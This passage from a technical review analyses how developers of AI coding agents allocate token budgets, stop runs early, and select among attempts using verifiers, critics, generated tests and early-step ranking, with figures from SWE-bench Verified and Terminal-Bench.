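If a score mainly recognises hard tasks, a developer can use it to decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget for a whole set of tasks. A policy repeatedly picks a task, draws one of its recorded runs at random and pays that run's cost. Once a run solves the task, the policy moves on to others. They compared these policies:

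- Round-robin takes the tasks in turn.
- A fixed ranking orders tasks by another model's success rate divided by the average token cost.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each task's success rate. It draws a random value from each distribution, divides it by the task's average cost, and runs the task with the highest result. It then updates that task's distribution.
- An oracle knows the agent's true success rate on every task.

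Thompson sampling can start from another model's results. If that model solved one task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten, the starting estimates of the success rates are about 0.83 and 0.17. If a run uses 20,000 tokens on the first task and 40,000 on the second, the expected returns are about 42 and 4 solved tasks per million tokens, so the policy nearly always begins with the first. It still occasionally tries tasks with uncertain estimates, because the values sampled for them are sometimes high.

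With Qwen3.6-35B, 500 tasks and a budget of 2 million tokens, round-robin solved 53 tasks on average, Thompson sampling 162, the fixed ranking 167 and the oracle 173. Information from another model isn't always this helpful. On the OpenHands runs, Thompson sampling solved 46 tasks when it started from another model's results and 53 when it started with no information.

These gains come from postponing hard and expensive tasks, so they matter only to a developer who can leave some tasks undone. The replay also makes allocation easier than it would be in practice. Every policy except round-robin used each task's average cost, taken from the complete records. All the policies also had access to whether a task was solved, which on live work requires good tests or a reliable reviewer.

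The group then compared allocation with stopping runs early on 250 tasks, using the model Laguna-XS.2. Their rebuilt version of Automata scored each run after five turns, and they tuned the stopping threshold on 250 other tasks. Stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and didn't beat round-robin. Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with the monitor than without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

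In simulations of monitors with a chosen within-task AUC, stopping runs began to improve on allocation alone at an AUC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The required AUC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the monitor's errors were concentrated on harder tasks. The early monitors already tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

On the OpenHands runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and began to help only at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget goes mostly to tasks that need few tokens and that the agent usually solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop. The required AUC therefore depends on the budget and the mix of tasks, so 0.84 is not a general standard.

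### How far the replays apply

Replaying logs is a sound way to evaluate policies that only stop runs, because the agent takes the same steps up to the stop whether or not a controller is monitoring it. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, prove that replay gives the same results on average as live use, provided the log preserves everything the policy and the evaluator need. Another recorded run is also a fair substitute for a cold restart, because a cold restart carries nothing over from the stopped run.

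Srinivasan and colleagues give no credit to runs that hit the token cap, although many may already contain a correct patch. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested the patch after every step of runs on SWE-bench Verified. In successful runs, the median share of steps that came after the first correct patch was 35% for a smaller Qwen3-Coder model and 60% for Laguna-XS.2. At 35%, a run that uses 60,000 tokens at a steady rate might have a correct patch after about 39,000. Submitting the current patch when a run hits the cap would help both original and replacement runs, but probably the replacements more, because they hit it more often.

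The replays can't test a restart that keeps saved edits, because no recorded run had those edits available. RestartSmart's gains with an overlay therefore don't contradict the failure of cold restarts.

The replays also used weak monitors. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the benefit of better information. The researchers took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B at tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. They rebuilt the state of each run at many steps and let the agent continue from there repeatedly, which gave a direct estimate of *V*. In 30 of the runs, they found a step, on average the seventh, at which a new run was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Of 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

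So a run's prospects can worsen early, even if monitors can't yet detect it. The 13-point gap is probably somewhat overestimated, because Shen and colleagues chose the steps where continuing looked worst in noisy estimates. The measurements show what a monitor could gain in principle, but they took an average of 331 continuations per run, which is too many for them to serve as a monitor themselves. Language models that read the complete log and marked the first mistake couldn't replace these measurements, since restarting at the marked steps lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 points.

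The total gain may also be small. Shen and colleagues estimate from their measured values that restarts would raise success from 44% to 57% on the affected tasks, which were only 21 of their 150. This assumes that the controller never restarts a run that would have succeeded. If the other tasks gained nothing, success over all 150 would rise by about 2 points.

Another weakness is that Srinivasan and colleagues count each message's tokens only once, whereas a provider charges for the growing history at every step. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) analysed bills for the coding agent Claude Code. Adding a token to the cache cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later read cost 0.1 times the normal price. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens. Ignoring the higher price of output, the first 25 steps cost as much as 122,500 ordinary input tokens, and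 the next 25 as much as 247,500. If a controller stops a 50-step run halfway and a new run takes 50 steps, the bill is a third higher than if the first run had continued. Counting each message once would make the increase a half, so the replays overstate the extra cost of a restart, but a replacement of the same length still costs more than continuing.

Waiting time is also missing. A restart makes the user wait for two runs, unless the developer starts the second before stopping the first. But if the developer stops a hopeless run without replacing it, the user learns sooner that the task needs a person.

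### When a lost success is cheap

Without a replacement, the decision depends on money. Yang and colleagues value a policy as the worth of the tasks it solves minus its cost. By that measure, a developer should end a run if

value of a solved task × *V* < cost of finishing the run.

If finishing costs $2 and a solved task is worth $20, the run should end when its chance of success falls below 10%.

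In FailFast's results for Qwen3.6-27B, the 5% budget saves 20.4% of the tokens and loses 3.2 successes per 100 runs. If cost is proportional to tokens, that saves the cost of about 6.4 average runs for each lost success. Loosening the budget to 25% loses another 12.8 successes and saves the cost of only about 2.2 runs for each. If a run costs $1, the 5% budget is worthwhile only when a solved task is worth less than about $6.40, and loosening it to 25% is worthwhile only when a solved task is worth less than about $2.20. A fix that would take an engineer an hour is worth far more than either amount.

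Stopping a run can still make sense when one success is as good as another, as when a developer collects successful runs to train a model. Without FailFast, each success takes the equivalent of about 1.5 average runs. FailFast reduces this to about 1.26 at the strict budget and 1.01 at the loose one. But the collection would contain fewer hard tasks, which may make it less useful.

A developer who only wants to avoid hard tasks is better off skipping them before the run starts. The early steps reveal a little more about a task's difficulty, but they use 20,000 tokens, which is a lot for so little information.

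Stopping a run when the work is done loses fewer successes for the money saved. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that submits the patch once the agent's own tests have passed twice with no code change in between. In 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the rule cut costs by 22.8% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 point, which saves the cost of about 23 average runs for each success lost. The test could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. With the SWE-agent scaffold, the same rule cut costs by about 54% and lowered the share solved by 2.8 points, saving the cost of about 19 runs for each success lost. With that scaffold, the agent often kept changing its patch after the tests had passed, and some of those changes fixed it.

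## Choosing among finished attempts

Comparing finished attempts is easier than monitoring unfinished runs because the verifier can read the whole log, including the final patch and any tests the agent ran. All the attempts are at the same task, so recognising that the task is hard doesn't help the verifier choose, and any improvement over a random choice must come from differences between the attempts.

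### Two attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p*, and the verifier's within-task AUC is *a*. The developer makes two independent attempts and keeps the one with the higher score. There are three cases:

- Both attempts succeed, with probability *p*². Either choice is right.
- Exactly one succeeds, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The verifier picks it with probability *a*.
- Both fail, with probability (1 − *p*)². Neither choice is right.

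The chance of keeping a successful attempt is therefore

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*.

For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.36 + 0.48*a*. When *a* = 0.5, it gives 0.60, the same as a single attempt. It rises to about 0.70 when *a* = 0.7 and to 0.84 for a perfect verifier.

The gain over a single attempt is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − 0.5), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task and *a* is the verifier's AUC. The gain is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero on tasks that the agent always or never solves, so it depends on how the success rate varies across tasks as well as on the average. If the agent solves every task 60% of the time, a verifier with an AUC of 0.7 adds 9.6 percentage points. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 20% of the time, its average is also 60%, but the same verifier adds only 3.2 points.

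### Why more attempts can lead to a worse choice

More attempts raise the highest success rate that selection can reach, which is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. This is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ for *N* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. But more attempts also give the verifier more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose *p* = 0.6 and the verifier ranks successes above failures, except that 2% of failures score higher than any success. Its within-task AUC is 0.98. It selects a successful attempt if at least one attempt succeeds and no failure is overscored, which has probability 0.992ᴺ − 0.392ᴺ.

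| Attempts | At least one succeeds | Verifier keeps a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 87.9% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 77.3% |

With 32 attempts, this nearly perfect verifier makes the wrong choice 23% of the time, because the choice depends on the few highest scores, while AUC weights every pair equally. Shum and colleagues saw this problem in verifiers trained on too few examples, some of which chose worse as the number of attempts grew.

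### SWE-RM with 32 runs per task

Shum and colleagues ran each policy model 32 times on each SWE-bench Verified task and kept the run that SWE-RM scored highest. This raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. All 32 runs for a task came from the same policy model, so SWE-RM must have detected real differences between them.

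The comparison also includes four earlier verifiers. Two read the log, and the other two generate tests and rank the patches by how many of those tests they pass. DeepSWE, an open coding agent, has a verifier of each kind. The first row of the table gives the result of a single run.

| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
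| Agentless, generated tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym, reads the log | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, reads the log | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, reads the log | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Every verifier helped the weakest policy model. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, selecting with three of the four earlier verifiers gave a lower result than a single run. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, but the 31 extra runs per task brought no clear benefit.

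On Flash's runs, the SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM had similar AUCs (0.776 and 0.783), but their choices differed by 10.8 points. The AUCs are pooled over all 16,000 runs, so they mostly reflect differences between tasks, which don't matter when choosing among attempts at the same task.

Much of SWE-RM's advantage seems to come from its ability to read long runs. The table shows how its choices depended on the size of its context window. The figures appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max.

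| Context window, in tokens | Runs that fit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

SWE-RM did hardly better than a single run when its context window was 32,000 tokens, the same size as the SWE-Gym verifier's. But window size can't be the only factor, because SWE-RM reached 70.6% with a window of 64,000 tokens, while DeepSWE's log-reading verifier reached 66.2% with 76,000. SWE-RM's larger training set probably accounts for some of that difference.

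The gains also require many extra runs. With Flash, 31 extra runs per task solved 10.4 more tasks in every 100, or about one more task for every 300 extra runs. With Max, each additional solved task took about 400 extra runs. Even with SWE-RM choosing among 32 runs per task, Flash solved fewer tasks than Max did with a single run per task.

### The OpenHands critic on 148 tasks

To test the OpenHands critic, Wang and colleagues ran each SWE-bench Verified task eight times, four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Claude Opus 4.5. Their main result covers the 148 tasks where at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. The best version of the critic chose a successful run on 73.8% of these tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

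This subset leaves out the 352 tasks on which all eight runs ended the same way. Omitting them makes the critic's effect easier to see, since no choice could change those results, but a developer can't know in advance which tasks will have mixed outcomes. The appendix gives 77.8% for the critic and 73.2% for a random choice, which match what the subset result would come to over all 500 tasks. The gain on the whole benchmark is therefore 4.6 points, compared with 15.9 on the subset.

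Most of this gain came from the first few attempts. According to the appendix, the critic reached 75.7% when choosing between two attempts, 77.6% with four and 77.8% with eight.

### One policy model or two

When Wang and colleagues tested the critic on runs of one policy model at a time, the gains on mixed-outcome tasks were much smaller. The table shows the gain over a random choice, in percentage points, for critics with different training.

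| Training of the critic | Sonnet, 4 runs | Opus, 4 runs | Both, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, success means all code survived | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Rubrics, success means at least half survived | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Rubrics, predicts the fraction that survived | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| Code survival without rubrics | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |

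With only four runs drawn from both models, the best critic gained 14.8 points, far more than it gained with four runs of either model alone, so the number of runs doesn't explain the difference.

More likely, the critics partly recognise which model produced a run, as the predictors in Shi and Assunção's study seemed to do. The critic in the third row is the clearest case. It did slightly better than random choice when choosing among runs from either model alone, but 12.3 points worse than random choice when choosing among runs from both. It almost certainly gave higher scores to the weaker model's runs.

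The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Two critics picked a successful run on 45.6% of the mixed tasks. If both nearly always picked a run by the weaker model, 45.6% is about that model's success rate on these tasks. A random choice gives the average of the two models, 57.9%, so the stronger model's rate would be about 70.2%. A critic that always picked the stronger model's runs would then gain 12.3 of the 15.9 points. The remaining 3.6 points are close to what the best critic gained within each model.

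Two other calculations are consistent with this estimate. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a different scaffold. If it did equally well here, always choosing an Opus run would gain 3.6 points over all 500 tasks, or about 12 on the 148 mixed ones. The second calculation uses fewer runs. A rule that picks an Opus run whenever there is one would achieve 57% of its full gain with two runs drawn at random from the eight, and 97% with four. The best critic achieved 56% and 93% of its own full gain.

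This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report each model's success rate or how often the critic picked each model. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as evidence that rubrics make a critic work across policy models. The rubrics did prevent the large loss on Opus runs that occurred without them. But if the estimate is right, using Opus for every run would give most of the headline gain without a critic.

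A developer who uses a single policy model will probably see gains closer to the smaller ones. At most 148 of the 500 tasks have mixed outcomes for one model, so gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points on those tasks add at most 1.2 and 0.8 points over the whole benchmark. The standard error on so few tasks is about 4 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

### Accepting the first good attempt

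Instead of making every attempt before choosing, the developer can score each one as it finishes and accept the first whose score is above a threshold. Let *s* be the chance that the critic accepts a successful attempt and *f* the chance that it accepts a failed one. It then accepts any given attempt with probability

*A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With no limit on the number of attempts, the developer makes 1/*A* attempts on average, and the accepted one is successful with probability *ps*/*A*. For *p* = 0.6, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5, *A* is 0.74, so the developer makes 1.35 attempts on average and ends with a success 73% of the time. On a hard task with *p* = 0.1, the same critic leads to an average of 1.85 attempts and a success rate of 17%.

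This method depends on how high the scores are, whereas choosing the best of several attempts depends only on their order. If a critic's scores mainly reflect task difficulty, it will accept the first attempt at an easy task and reject every attempt at a hard one until the developer reaches the limit. The extra attempts at hard tasks are wasted, and the results don't improve on either kind of task.

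Wang and colleagues tested this method on the 148 mixed-outcome tasks with a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of eight attempts, averaging over 100 random orders of the attempts. With the best critic, the method needed 1.35 attempts on average, which they report as 83% fewer than making all eight. This is 35% more than making a single attempt.

They also report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection, but neither the main text nor the appendix defines the random baseline for this test. The gain is larger than the 15.9 points from choosing among all eight attempts, although the critic saw far fewer of them. The two critics that did 12.3 points worse than random with eight attempts also gained 12.8 and 12.9 points in this test. The baseline may therefore be lower than the 57.9% of a random choice. Without a definition, the 17.7 points can't be compared with the 15.9 or added to 57.9%. The count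 of 1.35 attempts doesn't depend on the baseline.

OpenHands includes the critic in its software development kit, where a developer's program can request a score and use it to rank attempts or decide whether to accept one. The command-line tool can also accept the first attempt that scores above a user-set threshold. Both support iterative refinement, in which the agent keeps working on an attempt that scored too low. OpenHands reports test results for ranking and for accepting the first attempt above the threshold, but not for refinement.

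### Adding generated tests

A developer can also choose among attempts by running tests. The hidden tests aren't available on live work, so another model has to write new ones. *R2E-Gym* trained a 32-billion-parameter testing agent for this. The testing agent explores the repository, looks at the existing tests and writes a script with ten new ones. The scoring has two steps:

1. Run the project's existing tests on every patch. Any patch that passes fewer of them than the best patch gets a score of 0.
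2. Run the new tests on the remaining patches. Each patch's score is the number of tests it passes.

This method often can't separate the candidates. If all ten tests for the duration bug call the Python function, a patch that fixes only that function gets the same score as one that also fixes the command-line tool. A verifier that reads the log might detect that the agent edited only one of the two copies. But *R2E-Gym* found that such a verifier can give too much weight to the agent's stated reasoning and too little to the patch. It might then give a broken patch a high score because the agent's closing note sounds confident, even though a single test could show that the patch is broken.

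In the experiment, a 32-billion-parameter policy model attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times. A single run solved 34.4% of the tasks, and 64.4% of the tasks had at least one successful run among the 26. Selecting runs with generated tests alone or with a 14-billion-parameter log-reading verifier alone levelled off at 42% to 43%. Combining the two methods reached 49.4% with 16 runs and 51.0% with 26, about twice the gain over a single run that either method achieved alone.

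Generating more tests also improved the choice of patch, and could take less computation than making more attempts at the fix. This is plausible because extra tests help distinguish between existing patches, while extra attempts mainly help when every earlier attempt failed.

The hybrid result comes from a fairly weak policy model. Shum and colleagues found that DeepSWE's generated tests, which use an extended version of the same method, added 7 points for OpenHands-LM-32B, 3 for Flash and only 0.6 for Max. They didn't combine SWE-RM with generated tests, so it is unknown whether a hybrid would still help with a stronger verifier.

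### Prompted judges

The judge in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* is a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reads two attempts at once and rates each on a 20-point scale, separately for three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the log shows errors. The software takes the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, repeats each judgement eight times and averages the results. One comparison therefore takes 24 judgements, each requiring the model to read both complete logs.

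The weighted average helps by avoiding ties, as one example shows. Two agents had to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. The first waited five minutes for the original query to finish and then compared the two outputs. The second stopped waiting and compared against the original query's output on a modified copy of the database. The second agent's query failed the hidden test. When the judge gave a single rating from 1 to 5, it tied the two attempts 88 times out of 100 and preferred the correct one 12 times. Breaking the ties at random would make it right 56% of the time. With weighted averages on the 20-point scale, it was right 77% of the time and never tied.

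On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the judge ranked 74.7% of pairs of attempts correctly with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. Each pair contained two attempts at the same task, sometimes by different agents. GPT-5.5 is a closed model whose token probabilities aren't available, so the researchers had it write an analysis of each pair and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn that analysis into a score. This method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly with one evaluation, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 gave whole-number ratings itself.

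Comparing every pair of attempts becomes expensive as the number grows, because 20 attempts make 190 pairs. The software therefore runs a tournament:

1. Arrange the attempts in a random circle and compare each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, so a bias towards either position cancels out on average.
2. Take the attempts with the best results so far as reference attempts.
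3. Compare every attempt with each reference attempt, and keep the one with the highest average result.

On Terminal-Bench with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt solved 52.6% of the tasks on average. Comparing every pair of attempts raised this to 67.4% but took 13,111 comparisons. A tournament with one reference attempt reached 65.8%, about nine tenths of that gain, with 2,570 comparisons, about a fifth as many.

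On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three attempts per task, one each by Claude Opus 4.5 (which solved 76.8% of tasks), Gemini 3 Flash (75.8%) and MiniMax M2.5 (75.8%). Its choices solved 78.2%. Recognising the strongest model could account for only 0.7 points of the gain over the 76.1% average, so that objection is weaker here than for the OpenHands test. But the judge beat Opus alone by only 1.4 points, or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, the judge raised the result from 83.1% to 86.5%, a gain of about three of the 89 tasks.

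A verifier can choose a successful attempt only if there is one, so the following table compares each result with a ceiling, the share of tasks where at least one attempt succeeds. The ceiling for OpenHands is calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Attempts | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Ceiling | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R2E-Gym*, one method alone | 26 | 34.4% | 42–43% | 64.4% | about 27% |
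| *R2E-Gym*, hybrid | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| OpenHands critic, two policy models | 8 | 73.2% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 37% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Terminal-Bench | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

The methods cannot be ranked because their policy models and numbers of attempts differ too much. Still, only the hybrid, which both runs code and reads the log, achieved more than half of the possible gain.

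### Running checks on each result

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* relies more heavily on running code. It replays each attempt's commands to recreate the final state of the system, lists the task's requirements, and has agents run a check for each one. It ranks the attempts by the resulting verdicts, which range from verified to refuted.

The experiment used five recorded runs of each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. On 36 of the tasks, some runs succeeded and others failed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* chose a successful run for 30 of those 36, and the judge from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* did so for 24. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna. The judge gave 139 of the 180 runs scores between 0.45 and 0.55, so small errors could change its choice.

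Two details make the advantage less certain. First, the judge had to use Luna's written ratings instead of token probabilities. Its published result with probabilities from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, corresponds to about 28 of the 36. Second, the scoring counted a task as a success if any attempt tied for first place had passed, but a developer would have to pick one. This favours a method with only five possible verdicts, which makes ties more likely.

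The six misses had three causes, each affecting two tasks. In the first two tasks, the checks relied on something the failing agent had produced. In the next two, the system read a requirement too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image model that wasn't available.

The checks can also be stricter than the benchmark. One task asked for a fast routine to compute the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. An attempt passed the benchmark's tests, which used ordinary random matrices, but *Agent-as-a-Verifier* tried 4,083 arrays and found a two-by-two matrix with entries of very different sizes for which the routine returned a wrong eigenvector. Rejecting the attempt was correct by the task's wording, but a score based on the benchmark's labels counts the rejection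 as a mistake.

Such thorough checks take time. In a separate test, an agent that received the results of such checks while it was still working solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without them, but its runs took about ten times as long. The test didn't compare this with spending the extra time on several more attempts.

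## Ranking unfinished runs and single actions

Choosing among finished attempts requires running every attempt to the end. A developer can avoid much of that computation by starting several runs, ranking them partway through and continuing only the best.

Suppose eight runs would each take 50 steps, every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and the policy model rereads the whole history at each step. The model then reads 2.55 million tokens per run, or 20.4 million for all eight. In the first 25 steps of a run, it reads only 0.65 million. Stopping the four weakest runs at step 25 therefore reduces the total to 4 × 2.55 + 4 × 0.65 = 12.8 million tokens, or 37% less. Stopping seven reduces it to 7.1 million, or 65% less.

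The saving is worthwhile only if the cut usually keeps a run that will succeed. If each run has a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight runs succeeds 57% of the time, but at least one of four runs kept at random succeeds only 34% of the time. With a 60% chance per run, the figures are 99.9% and 97.4%, so even a random cut does little harm. On hard tasks, the saving is worthwhile only if the runs' prospects already differ at step 25 and the verifier can detect the difference.

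### Contextual Early Reward

Yao and colleagues call their method Contextual Early Reward, or CER. It produced the gains at step 20 described earlier, and works as follows:

1. The policy model starts eight runs, and the software pauses each after 20 steps.
2. The software retrieves six lessons from other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each lesson by comparing runs with known results, on a task where the judge had ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Yao and colleagues kept a lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking of those runs.
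3. The judge, which is the same model as the policy model, reads the eight prefixes and writes criteria for this task and stage. Each criterion has a weight and a five-point scale.
4. The judge scores all eight prefixes on the same criteria and cites evidence from the log for each score. If some runs tie, it writes further criteria to separate them.
5. The policy model continues the best run to the end. With a larger budget, the software first makes eight new 20-step continuations of the leading runs and ranks those.

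A run's total is the weighted average of its criterion scores. For the duration bug, the judge might produce these scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Criterion | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every copy of the pattern | 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reproduces the bug in the command-line tool | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The evidence for run A's first score would be the search output that lists both files.

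### Why a shared error cancels

Suppose the true chances of success are 0.6 for run A and 0.1 for run B. Both scores are 0.2 too high, but run A still comes first and the gap between them is still 0.5. In general, if each score *s*ᵢ equals the true chance *v*ᵢ plus an error *b* that is the same for every run in the group, then

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ = (*v*ᵢ + *b*) − (*v*ⱼ + *b*) = *v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ.

CER's scores contain a large error that depends on the step. Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron 3 Ultra run per task and scored each run on its own at every tenth step. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the final results were the same throughout. The log loss rose from 0.755 to 3.514, and even the lower figure is worse than always predicting a 50% chance. An alarm that fires below a fixed score would therefore fire mostly on runs that had just begun. Comparing runs at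 the same step removes the part of the error that they share.

### Results at 20 to 80 steps

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the tokens used per task, including those the judge used.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra: solved | Tokens | Qwen3.6-27B: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random run | 58.6% | 3.2M | 64.5% | 0.6M |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 4.0M | 68.6% | 1.9M |
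| CER, 40 steps | 65.2% | 6.3M | 70.2% | 4.0M |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.1M | 71.4% | 5.0M |
| CER, 80 steps | 67.6% | 11.2M | 71.0% | 5.3M |
| Best judge of eight finished runs | 63.4% | 26.0M | 69.4% | 5.4M |
| At least one of eight finished runs succeeds | 76.2% | 25.2M | 78.6% | 5.1M |

With Nemotron, ranking at step 20 cost 26% more than a single run and about 85% less than judging eight finished runs. Qwen's runs are much shorter, so 20 steps are a large part of each one, and ranking at step 20 cost three times as much as a single run. At 80 steps, CER cost almost as much as finishing all eight runs.

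The improvement after step 20 could come from the judge having more evidence, or from the software having created new continuations of the best runs, which give the agent more chances to succeed. The OpenHands critic in this comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, ranked the same eight runs at every depth. Its result with Nemotron was 57.8% at step 20 and 59.6% at step 80, so a longer prefix does not necessarily lead to a better choice.

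The published totals indicate how much of the early gain came from runs that had finished by step 20. With Nemotron, at least one run had finished on 47 tasks, and CER solved 39 of those. Over all 500 tasks, CER solved 31 more than a random choice. For the 47 tasks to explain the whole difference, a random choice would have to solve only 8 of them, which is very unlikely for such easy tasks, so most of the gain must come from ranking unfinished runs. With Qwen, there were 114 such tasks. For them to explain the whole difference, a random choice would have to solve about 77 of them (67%), which is close to its overall average, so finished runs could explain much more of Qwen's gain.

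The judge seems unable to assess an early prefix well without seeing the other runs beside it. Yao and colleagues tested this on a small sample of 100 tasks by having the judge write criteria for each run separately and score it alone. At step 20, the share of tasks solved with Qwen fell from 73% to 65%, below the 68% for an average run. With Nemotron it fell from 63% to 60%, compared with 58.5% for an average run. Removing the lessons mattered less, lowering Qwen's result by two points and raising Nemotron's by two.

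### Training on unfinished runs

Yao and colleagues also used CER in reinforcement learning to train a policy model, Qwen3.5-9B. The training tasks had known test results, so GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria in advance by comparing past successes and failures at each task. During training, each run stopped after 40 steps and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored it. The training software subtracted the group's average score from each run's score, which removes any error shared by the whole group.

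The trained model solved 51.6% of the held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% after training on full runs with test results and 44.5% before training. CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. The 1.9-point advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs, but a large token saving with no visible loss in performance is useful even without that advantage. The saving does not account for the past runs that GPT-5.6 Sol needed to write the criteria.

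The result is partly because test scores are often identical for all eight runs of a task, which leaves nothing to learn from. Full-run training discarded 34.3% of groups for this reason, while CER discarded 9.9%. When two runs had different test results, CER's scores agreed with the tests 60.9% of the time.

### When a run can't be rewound

From its second round on, CER needs several copies of the same half-finished run. Copying the files is easy, but the agent may also have started background processes, such as a server or a long test. Zainullina and colleagues explain that the standard tool for saving a running container (the agent's isolated environment) can't reliably preserve shared memory or communication between processes.

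The alternative is to start a fresh container and repeat the commands that led to the earlier state. If a search tries three extra actions at each of 50 steps, it has to repeat 3 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 3,675 commands. Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* points out that some of these may be slow test suites. Commands that depend on the time, the network or the order in which processes run may also give different results when repeated. These problems rule out methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to earlier states many times to try other moves.

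Zainullina and colleagues avoid the problem by judging actions before executing them:

1. At each step, the policy model proposes four actions.
2. A critic with 70 billion parameters estimates the chance of eventual success after each action, using only the log and the text of the action.
3. The agent executes the action with the highest estimate. The others never touch the container.

They call this *one-step lookahead*. They trained the critic on 80,000 runs. Labelling each step with a mix of the final result and the critic's own estimates at later steps worked better than using the final result alone. The mixed labels are less noisy but can carry over the critic's errors.

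They combined lookahead with choosing among finished runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a random sample of 50 from SWE-bench Verified. The software reran any attempt that ended without a submission, up to ten times.

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 finished runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

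For the Qwen model, lookahead improved results as much as making five full runs. It also takes less computation from the policy model, which writes more actions but doesn't have to process a whole new run. But the sample has only 50 tasks, and Zainullina and colleagues chose the settings on those same tasks. On the full benchmark, the Qwen model with eight proposed actions and 15 runs solved 40.8%. An earlier version of the system had solved 48% of the sample but 40.6% of the full benchmark, and Nebius attributes part of that drop to tuning on the sample.

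Proposing more than eight actions brought no further improvement. Always taking the highest-scoring action favours actions that the critic overrates, and consistent with this, lookahead raised the average score of failing runs. Nebius found no benefit from prompting GPT-4o to choose the actions instead, so the critic's training still mattered.

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria written for each task to choose actions. One model writes the criteria from the issue and the repository, such as which files should matter and what kind of edit to expect. A second model, trained to rank pairs of finished runs, scores the run so far with each proposed action appended. The agent favours actions with high scores.

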